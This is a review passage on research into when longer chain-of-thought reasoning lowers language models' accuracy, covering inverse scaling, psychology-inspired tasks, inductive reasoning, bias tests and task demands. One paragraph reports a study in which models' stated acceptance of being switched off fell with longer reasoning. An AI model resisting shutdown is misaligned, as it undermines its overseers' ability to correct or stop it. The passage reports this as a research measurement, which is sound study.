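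They also used GPT-4o to mark errors in the models' reasoning and counted how often a response with at least one error still reached the right answer. On LogiQA2, this happened 24.5% of the time for instruction-tuned models and 11.1% for thinking models. On three other benchmarks, covering visual puzzles, mathematics and a broad exam, it happened two to three times as often for thinking models as for instruction-tuned models. The rates were about equal on the remaining two.

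These percentages don't measure overall accuracy, since a model that makes few errors may make them only on the hardest questions. The two groups also differ in training as well as in how long they reason. The instruction-tuned models usually reasoned too, breaking the problem into explicit steps in 84% to 92% of their responses on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. The LogiQA2 result therefore compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, and doesn't show that the models would do better with none.

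### The length of reasoning as a dose

Another approach is to measure how accuracy changes as reasoning gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to make long reasoning fail. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can go with lower accuracy, but they are only weak evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

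Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they prompted the model to use a specified amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens. In the natural version, they specified no length, collected five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

The simplest task was counting. A prompt might say that someone had an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. In both versions of the experiment, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning lengthened. With irrelevant Python code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. In the natural version only, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors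 fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest.

Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One question began like the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle about people in a room, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often started solving the birthday paradox instead. Adding more distractors made OpenAI's o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

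Another task, closer to everyday judgement, was predicting students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. Adding examples of 8 or 16 real students and their grades to the prompt made every model more accurate and largely prevented the shift towards poor predictors.

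Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. These questions have no correct answer, so the results measure the models' stated preferences rather than their accuracy.

### Why longer answers can be wrong more often

Harder questions tend to draw longer reasoning, so a link between long reasoning and wrong answers doesn't show that the length caused the errors. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and long reasoning does better on both. It gets 95% of the easy ones right, compared with 90% for short reasoning, and 40% of the hard ones, compared with 30%. If the model uses short reasoning on nine in ten easy questions and long reasoning on nine in ten hard ones, 84% of its answers with short reasoning will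 be right, but only about 46% of those with long reasoning.

Gema and colleagues' natural version avoids this problem because every question contributes one response to each rank. But a similar problem could still arise within a question, since one response may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to resolve the contradiction. In the longest responses to their logic-grid puzzles, the model often tested many possibilities and doubted sound deductions, while in the shortest it worked through the clues systematically. The length could have caused the confusion or resulted from it.

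The controlled version is better evidence about causes because the experimenter sets the requested length. DeepSeek R1's collapse on the counting task did not appear in that version, which suggests that its long natural responses were partly a result of the model struggling. The decline on the logic-grid puzzles was also weaker and less consistent when the prompt set the length. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that models are more prone to unfocused reasoning when the prompt doesn't set a length. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task appeared in both versions, so it is stronger evidence that asking for more reasoning can hurt performance. However, the request changed the prompt's wording as well as the length, and models followed the requested amounts only loosely.

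Nyandwi and colleagues found something similar with expressions of doubt. Across their text benchmarks, responses that acknowledged uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than those that did not. They then compared responses to the same question, using eight responses from the small model Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics questions. The difference almost disappeared in the model's thinking version. The two analyses used different questions and models, but the result is what we would expect if hard questions lead to both doubt and errors.

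A more specific claim is that accuracy follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. Gema and colleagues found a noisy trend of this shape when o3 chose its own reasoning length on the counting task with Python distractors, mainly with more than two distractors. On the logic-grid puzzles with set reasoning lengths, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then improved again.

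The reasoning length that gives the highest accuracy, where there is one, can also change with training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, before the new training, models answering questions about sound became much less accurate as their reasoning got longer. Training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning made accuracy climb to 76.5%, and adding a penalty for needless length produced a peak of 77.1% at 35 to 40 tokens. When accuracy falls at some length, the cause may therefore be how a particular model learned to reason rather than a limit set by the task.

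## Psychology experiments in which deliberation hurts

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Someone who describes a face may then fail to recognise it, and someone who looks for the rule behind a set of examples may settle on a wrong one. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such findings to look for tasks on which a chain of thought worsens models' performance. They grouped the human evidence into six kinds of task and rebuilt a representative study of each kind at a much larger scale for models that read text or images.

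They didn't assume that models think as people do. A human weakness should carry over only if models share its cause. Language describes some things badly, and people who explain what they see tend to reach for broad, simple rules. Models trained on language may well have both limitations. Other human failures come from a small working memory or a lack of training in logic, which models need not share. Liu and colleagues therefore expected harm on three of the tasks and thought it less likely on the other three. The results for GPT-4o show the overall pattern:

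| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Match two pictures of the same face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Notice a logical inconsistency (one of three sets) | 51.4% | 94.3% |
| Judge the water level in a tilted cup | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments (easiest set) | 80% | 87% |

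### Artificial grammars

In an artificial-grammar experiment, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They often judge well without being able to say why. In some studies, though not all, telling people to look for the rules makes their judgments less accurate.

The hidden rules are a diagram of a few points connected by arrows, each labeled with a letter. A string is valid if some path from start to finish spells it. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars with six points each. For every grammar, they gave the model 15 valid strings and asked whether each of 44 new ones was valid, one at a time. Half of the new strings were valid and half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50% on the 4,400 problems.

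GPT-4o got the following item wrong when it reasoned before answering. The 15 examples were FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, DZGBDMR, DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, FDXDC, FDMUXDC, DGUMQR, FDQXDC, DGBDC, FDMQQR, DGQQR, DZZGR, DGQQUC and FDMUMR. The new string was DGBDQC, which is valid. GPT-4o first said that all the examples have seven letters, but only six do. It then listed the letters it had seen in each position. It left B out of the list for third place, although DGBDC has one there, but still approved the B in the new string. Finally, it rejected the string for having only six letters.

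Comparing the string more loosely with the examples would have favoured the right answer. DGBDQC is the example DGBDC with a Q inserted, and every pair of neighbouring letters in it (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occurs somewhere in the examples. Familiar pairs are good evidence that a string is valid, though not proof, and attention can pick up such overlaps across all 15 strings at once. GPT-4o's written reasoning instead relied on a simple but false rule.

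Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each lost between 6 and 9 percentage points of accuracy. Three other Llama models lost only about 2 percentage points, but their direct answers had scored just 54% to 61%, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the harm persisted when Liu and colleagues changed the randomness of its answers and when they used grammars with four or five points. On grammars with three points, its accuracy was perfect under both prompts.

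The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues had no direct-answer score for o1-preview because they couldn't switch off its reasoning. GPT-4o's own score on a subset of the same size fell to 62.5% with a chain of thought. GPT-4o therefore lost about 31 points on that subset and 23 points on the full set, which are still very large drops.

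Better reasoning prompts recovered little of the lost accuracy. Having GPT-4o write five lines of thought and vote on the best one raised its score from 62.5% to 64.6%. Telling it to look for pairs of neighbouring letters, a sensible method for these grammars, raised it only to 68.4%. The model's direct answers were much better, so it evidently had the ability, but even a good hint didn't let it use that ability when it reasoned in writing.

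### Faces and verbal overshadowing

Describing a face can make it harder to recognize, an effect psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*. In the original experiment, published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from eight similar faces. About 38% of those who had first written a description of him succeeded, compared with 64% of those who had not.

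The effect has replicated well, although its size varies. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that people who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than people who didn't, and those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports the same kind of loss in both age groups with new materials. But *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* points out that describing someone can also improve later recognition.

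These experiments test memory, whereas a model can look back at the original picture. Liu and colleagues gave each model one face and five candidates in the same prompt and asked which candidate showed the same person. *Let's talk about faces* reports the closest human result. People who had been describing faces to each other became slightly worse at matching pairs of faces in front of them, though tiredness could also explain the decline.

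Liu and colleagues built 500 face-matching problems from computer-generated faces. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so a short description couldn't tell them apart. All six models scored lower with a chain of thought. Claude 3 Opus fell from 44.0% to 29.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. The two open models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, with or without a chain of thought, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person. Their results are therefore weak evidence about face matching, and the useful evidence comes from the other four models.

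Reasoning seems to make GPT-4o worse at recognising faces, but the cause is still unclear. The natural explanation is that the model comes to rely on a description that leaves out what matters. In one failure, it compared ears, hairstyle and clothing and then chose the wrong person. But a further test by Liu and colleagues fits this explanation poorly. They made 100 problems in which the candidates had different descriptions. If the only trouble were that words can't distinguish similar faces, the loss should have shrunk. Instead, GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 32% with reasoning, a much larger loss than before, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the harm generalises. They also asked GPT-4o whether just two pictures showed the same person, and its score fell from 72% to 62%, which makes it less likely that reasoning merely confused the order of the pictures.

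### Labels with exceptions

Asking people to explain what they observe helps them find broad patterns, but it slows them down when the pattern has exceptions. To test this in models, Liu and colleagues made 240 lists of ten vehicles, each belonging to class A or class B. Every vehicle had a description suggesting a cold or a warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers". The climate predicted the class 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate and three irrelevant features.

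The model guessed the class of each vehicle in turn and was shown the right answer after each guess. It then repeated the list, in a new order each time, until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. The earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt, so from the second pass on it only had to find the same plate there and copy the label.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to master the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it used a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, it often failed to master the list at all, and its accuracy levelled off at eight vehicles out of ten, which is what the climate rule alone would achieve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 passes, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. Reasoning did help GPT-4o on the first pass, when it had no earlier answers to look up. Liu and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought drew the model towards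 a general rule and away from the correct answers already in its prompt.

The right prompt removed this harm. GPT-4o mastered only 11 of 30 lists when told to focus on the licence plate, but 14 of 15 when told to check whether any earlier vehicle had the same plate. With both instructions, it got every list right on the second pass, as it did when answering directly. Its direct answers show that it could already use the information without being given a strategy. Looking up a plate is easy to do in writing, which may be why a hint worked here and did so little for the grammars.

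The comparison is flawed because the two prompts differ in more than the request for reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt also included an instruction to "feel free to guess and explain your reasoning" if unsure, because the model sometimes refused to answer without it. In both prompts, the question was which class the vehicle was "more likely" to belong to, and this wording may itself encourage a general rule.

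### Tasks on which models differ from people

People untrained in logic get worse at noticing that two statements are inconsistent after explaining how both could be true. For example, "If it rains, then it is always the case that the street is wet" is inconsistent with "It rains, but it is not the case that the street is wet", but consistent with "It is not the case that the street is wet". Liu and colleagues made 3,216 such problems. On the two larger sets, GPT-4o rose from slightly above guessing to about 94%, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 50–56% to about 82%.

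Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the logic in the models' training data. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, whose direct answers were much better than GPT-4o's, lost 4 to 8 points on the same two sets. Reasoning may therefore have helped most where direct answers failed almost completely.

The cup task shows two rectangular glasses, one of them partly filled, and asks how full the other should be so that both start to pour at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Five models chose among four marked heights in 100 drawings. They scored between 35% and 42% with direct answers and between 31% and 40% with a chain of thought, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of movement that reasoning in words could disrupt. But 100 drawings could easily be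 too few to detect a modest effect. The task can also be solved with simple geometry. If the glasses stay at least half full, the gap between water and rim must be the same fraction of the width in both. A later model that could read the drawing accurately might therefore gain a great deal from reasoning.

In the apartment study, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for a few seconds each. Those who then deliberated made worse choices than those who were distracted. Liu and colleagues gave models 80 statements about each apartment and left them all in the prompt, which removed the burden on memory. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10 to 14 points at every level of difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 43% to 20% even on the easiest set, but often because it never gave an answer. The best apartment was defined as the one with the highest average rating across its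 features, so a model can find it by adding up, which chain of thought does well. The task is therefore a weak test of whether deliberation spoils an overall impression.

### Whether the heuristic works

Liu and colleagues checked their method statistically. They had 50 comparisons between direct answers and reasoning across the six tasks, and took another 378 from Sprague and colleagues' tests on ordinary benchmarks. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the 378 and calculated each sample's average change. No random sample had a larger average loss than the six tasks, and only 11 had at least as many individual losses.

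This is good evidence that the six tasks differ from ordinary benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the heuristic finds tasks on which reasoning hurts. Reasoning usually helps on ordinary benchmarks, so tasks on which it made no difference would also stand out. Excluding the vehicle task, which was scored differently, the 47 published comparisons average a loss of only about 0.3 points, because gains on logic offset most of the losses elsewhere. If the three apartment results in which Llama often gave no answer are also excluded, the average becomes a gain of about 1.9 points. The statistical test also treats the 50 comparisons as independent, although they come from six tasks and include the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o.

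The more useful claim is that researchers can predict which human failures will carry over to models. Deliberation did hurt performance on the three tasks where Liu and colleagues expected it to, but six tasks are too few to establish the claim. Predictions registered in advance for new tasks would test it better.

### Learning a pattern from examples

The grammar and vehicle tasks both require inductive reasoning, which means inferring a general pattern from particular cases. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested inductive reasoning more widely, with 16 models and nine sets of problems. Each problem shows a few inputs with their outputs, such as lists of numbers before and after some change, and asks for the output of a new input. Models scored 5.1 points higher on average when they answered directly than when they wrote out a chain of thought. On the two sets where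 the number of examples could be varied, the gap widened as more were added. Each model answered under both prompts, so differences between models can't explain the result.

Part of the harm comes from the length of the reasoning alone. Zheng and colleagues had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, presumably because it separated the examples from the answer. But on two of the sets, accuracy was lower with real reasoning than with filler, so the content of the reasoning must also have done harm. Moving the reasoning before the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer, raised accuracy substantially, but not to the level of direct answers.

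The stated rules were often wrong even when the answers were right. In one set of problems, about translating an invented language, models identified the rule and applied it correctly on 5.3% of problems, yet their chains of thought reached the right answer on 16.7%. Zheng and colleagues infer that a model still draws on the examples implicitly while it writes, and that this sometimes leads it to the right answer despite a bad rule. The patterns in these problems are all easy to put into words, unlike the resemblance among grammar strings. Models seem to struggle more with finding the rule than with expressing it, since they were better at applying a given rule than at working one out.

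Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, report a larger gap, but their comparison is weaker. They invented rules for chess and three other games, such as a piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and asked models to infer the rules from records of play. On one chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, succeeded 55–65% of the time, while reasoning models succeeded less than 25% of the time. But the two groups were different models, and three of the four reasoning models were small. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct.

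The most common mistake Jin and colleagues found was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as the suits of playing cards. They then gave the reasoning models a template to follow, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on several hidden rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the others. Poor reasoning had therefore kept these models from doing some of what they were capable of, although the worked examples may also have taught them part of the method.

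Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that every task has an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which errors grow. In their model, the distance e between the current belief and the truth changes at each step as follows:

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

Here α measures how relevant the step is, γ how far the belief moves in response, and ε is random error. The equation gives an ideal length only with a further assumption, such as that later steps are worse than earlier ones. If the quality of the steps stays constant and their errors are independent, the expected squared error x follows xₖ = qxₖ₋₁ + c for some fixed, non-negative q and c, so it either falls steadily or rises steadily as steps are added.

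Reasoning does not harm every kind of induction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that in-context examples and reinforcement learning moderately improve both inductive reasoning and the search for explanations of observations. The models it tested were already accurate on simple problems with a single hypothesis to find. Reasoning may do less damage when the right rule is easy to discover.

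### Evidence from newer models

All the models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2024, and there appears to be no published rerun of the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Later models could well do better. GPT-4o's failure on DGBDQC began with a plain mistake about the length of the examples, which a model that reasons better might avoid or correct.

The closest follow-up, *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025), compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini on three experiments with artificial languages. In one, the models judged strings from a grammar and got feedback after each one. Both improved with practice, and GPT-4o was generally more accurate. In another, on word order, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, often because it didn't exactly match one it had studied, while GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the valid ones. In the third, on plural endings, o3-mini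 was closer to human adults than GPT-4o was. These mixed results again come from two different models, and Ma and Xu set o3-mini to low reasoning effort.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests newer models with thinking on and off, on tasks such as recognising palindromes. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off, while the setting made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. The paper's explanation is that reasoning makes the answer format less consistent on tasks the models have nearly mastered. If so, the lower score with thinking on may reflect formatting rather than worse judgement of the strings, and the result gives only limited support to the findings on grammars.

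### Implicit social bias

If reasoning weakens a model's use of patterns learned from data, it might also weaken stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. In this version, the model assigns one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, to each word in a list about careers and family. The score is the share of career words given to Ben, plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. A fully stereotyped response scores 1, an even split scores 0 and a fully reversed response scores −1.

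Apsel and Jones ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off and on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step-by-step prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

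Claude's average fell by 69%, with reductions of up to 91% in some settings. The gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 is weaker evidence because they are different models. The changes for Gemini and Llama were small enough to be due to chance.

If reasoning made models less sensitive to learned associations in general, it should affect other words too. Apsel and Jones therefore repeated the test with neutral words that often appear near positive or negative ones. "Restore", for example, often appears near words such as "peace", and "cause" near words such as "damage". Reasoning didn't reliably change these associations in any of the models. The test used only eight such words, but the result suggests that reasoning affected stereotypes in particular. A likely reason is that developers train models to avoid social bias, and reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply that training. Different training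 could also explain why Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

Whether the lower scores are an improvement depends on what one wants to know. The test has no correct answers, and a model could score zero by recognising it as a test of bias and alternating the names, which wouldn't show that it would treat two job applicants fairly. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that bias may persist in subtler forms, and they cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more explicit measures. The direct answers are the better guide to which associations a model has learned, because thinking changes how much the stereotypes show in Claude's answers without removing them from the model.

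According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. For example, "Some of the guests left" normally suggests that others stayed, but it is literally true even if everyone left. Whether the literal reading is a mistake depends on whether the task is to determine what the sentence states or what the speaker meant.

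## Making the test easier without changing the ability it measures

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet talk. A test that required them to say the word would miss what they understand. Having to speak is an example of what developmental psychologists call *task demands*, which are challenges that come from the test and not from the ability it should measure. Other task demands include remembering several pieces of information and holding back a response.

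In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models. They tested each ability in two formats, one with higher task demands than the other, and called the difference in performance the *demand gap*. Lowering task demands differs from setting easier problems. In an arithmetic test, using bigger numbers makes the calculation itself harder, whereas turning the sums into stories adds a task demand.

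Hu and Frank predicted that weak models would resemble young children, whose performance suffers most from extra demands. The gap between the two formats should then be widest in models with few parameters or little training. A weak model that simply lacked the ability should do equally badly in both.

### Asking for a judgement and comparing probabilities

One can find out whether a model knows some grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better. One can also skip the question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

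| Word | "Every child has studied" | "Every child have studied" |
|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| child | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| has / have | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| studied | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Product | 1 in a billion | 0.08 in a billion |

Both products are tiny because any particular sentence is rare, but the test depends only on their ratio. This model assigns the grammatical sentence 12.5 times the probability of the other, so it passes.

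Now suppose someone shows the same model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks which is better. It gives "1" a probability of 0.40 and "2" a probability of 0.45 whichever order the sentences come in, so it is right only when the grammatical sentence comes second. Over both orders it scores 50%, the same as guessing, although its word probabilities strongly favour the grammatical sentence.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that asking a model a question and comparing the probabilities it assigns can give different results. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on predicting a sentence's last word, choosing a plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview") and judging grammar. They worded each question three ways. Comparing probabilities nearly always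 gave the best results, and most exceptions were in choosing plausible endings. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. On grammar, models that did better than guessing improved when they saw both sentences together rather than one at a time.

Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language can't show that the model lacks the linguistic knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities the model assigns as its competence and its answers as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a slip given more time, but that for a model "further time and resources are of no use". Models do better on many other tasks when they write out their reasoning, which is evidence against his claim as a general one.

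The method only works when researchers can access a model's probabilities, so most evidence of this kind comes from open models. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing arbitrary probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Four abilities in two formats

Hu and Frank used this contrast for two abilities. For two others, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from fixed options, where the researcher determines the choice by comparing the options' probabilities.

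| Ability | Example | Heavier demands | Lighter demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Complete a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the options |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together. The chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the price | Compare the right answer, $1.50, with the tempting one, $3 |
| Word prediction | Finish a passage whose last word is "coffee" | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
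| Grammaticality | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which is more grammatical | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

Solving the grids requires finding patterns. In one grid, the first row is 593, 892, 197; the second is 847, 143, 542; and the third is 122, 527 and a blank. Within each row, the first digits are 5, 8 and 1 and the last digits are 3, 2 and 7, each in some order, and the middle digits are all the same. The blank is therefore 823.

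The 13 models came from five open families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral) and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so answering a direct question may be unusually demanding for them.

On all four abilities, the demand gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The trend was statistically significant for analogy and word prediction, barely significant for grammaticality (p = 0.046), and not significant for reflective reasoning. The Pythia models were an exception, with a roughly constant gap on every ability except word prediction. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the Pythia models had far less training text.

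Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested ten versions of OLMo 7B saved at different stages of its training. On analogies, the model's score at first rose faster when it chose an answer than when it had to write one. On word prediction, the direct measure soon levelled off at a high score, while answers to the explicit question kept improving. Someone who used only the more demanding format would have concluded that both abilities developed later than they did.

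Guessing could explain some of the gap between writing and choosing. A model that cannot work out the price of the coat will still choose $1.50 over $3 about half the time, but it will almost never write $1.50. It will show a large demand gap without having any hidden ability. Hu and Frank's measure compares the odds of a correct answer in the two formats and does not correct for guessing. Guessing is less of a concern for the grammar results, because it scores 50% in both formats, and for word prediction, which involves no choice.

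The easier format can be misleading, as the reflective problems show. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, while large models strongly preferred the tempting one. But the small models were much more likely to write something else altogether. They probably understood the problem no better than the large models and just hadn't learned the shortcut that leads to the tempting answer, $3.

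### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a difficulty is part of the ability or only part of the test. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the analogy problems they tested. In one type, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The usual answer is i j k m.

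A model has seen the ordinary alphabet often, so it might solve letter-string problems through familiarity. *Counterfactual tasks* test for this by changing a familiar convention while keeping the reasoning the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this design to many kinds of problem. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) applied it to letter strings by putting a shuffled alphabet in the prompt, and GPT-3 then did much worse than people.

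Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 28 altered alphabets and some alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people solved 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. People also did badly on harder problems, so the difference between people and models was smaller there.

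Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models failed because they count badly. Using an unfamiliar alphabet, they argued, requires converting letters into positions. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One problem used an alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n and changed q a h v to q a h m. GPT-4 wrote code that found v at position 15 and m at position 17. It then applied the same two-place shift to the last letter of k w b f, which gave the correct answer, k w b t.

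When GPT-4 could use code, it solved 40 of 60 problems based on neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 based on steps of two, about as many as people did. Without code it did much worse. Its errors also supported the explanation, because it failed nine of the ten problems about extending a sequence in steps of two, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the step.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that the solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, not that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 evidently understood this. When they asked it directly, it always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one at least 97% of the time. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. On their account, a difficulty is a mere task demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. People also have to keep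 track of how many steps to take, but they can look back at the alphabet, so this is less demanding for them.

The experiment doesn't show whether counting was the obstacle, because Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning alone might have produced much of the gain. Counting also doesn't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. When they moved the blank in a digit grid away from the bottom-right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions they checked.

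In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) ran the scrambled-alphabet problems on newer models and did not mention using code. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the problems with neighbouring letters and 97.3% of those with steps of two, compared with 51.5% for people on the steps-of-two problems in the earlier study. More reasoning helped, since GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the neighbouring-letter problems with low effort. GLM-5.3 solved 58.7% of the neighbouring-letter problems and 29.5% of those with steps of two, and the three other models fell in between.

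A model therefore now seems able to overcome the obstacle by reasoning in writing. But Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, had no condition without reasoning, and took their problems from a set that has been public for years, so newer models may have trained on it. The scoring may also understate what some models can do. Several did worst at repairing a faulty sequence, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% on steps of two. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 problems of this type, but 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Exact-match scoring treats such an answer the same as a failure to see any analogy.

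### Code as a wider remedy

Code execution might handle the counting and bookkeeping in many other tasks. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested four ordinary models against reasoning models from the same developers. The eight tasks included fixing typos, writing under constraints, tracking objects in a story, listing unrelated words, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

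Their method, CodeAdapt, lets a model alternate between writing and running code for up to ten turns. It also puts two solved examples in the prompt. The model generates these itself from five practice problems, and the method keeps solutions that help it solve the other practice problems. The average scores were:

| Method | All eight tasks | Constrained writing (Collie) | Object tracking | Arithmetic puzzle | Competition mathematics |
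|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 46.6 | 26.5 | 56.2 | 39.7 | 35.0 |
| Code alone | 48.3 | 41.9 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 47.9 |
| Code and two examples | 66.5 | 53.6 | 62.8 | 89.5 | 48.8 |
| Reasoning models | 61.9 | 39.5 | 53.7 | 81.6 | 71.8 |

Code alone scored barely higher than a chain of thought, and it lowered scores on some tasks. The examples seem to have taught the models when and how to use code. Examples without code raised DeepSeek V3's average only from 44.7 to 50.1, compared with 70.1 for the full method.

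Some of the gains came from something other than having code do the counting. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on the object-tracking stories while rarely using code, so that improvement must have had another source. On constrained writing, a program can check whether each sentence ends with the required word, and the model can then correct its draft. Although the models' weights never changed, the interpreter did the exact calculations, so the scores don't show that the models could have done them on their own.

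### Whether the easier format is a fair test

A format with lighter demands can give away part of the answer. Listing the options reveals what kind of answer to look for. The same concern arises with questions about characters' beliefs and with recognising a fact rather than recalling it. Options can also add demands. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was more analogous to a third. It was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports that small models scored close to chance when the options were in the prompt, and the researchers added solved examples to help with the format.

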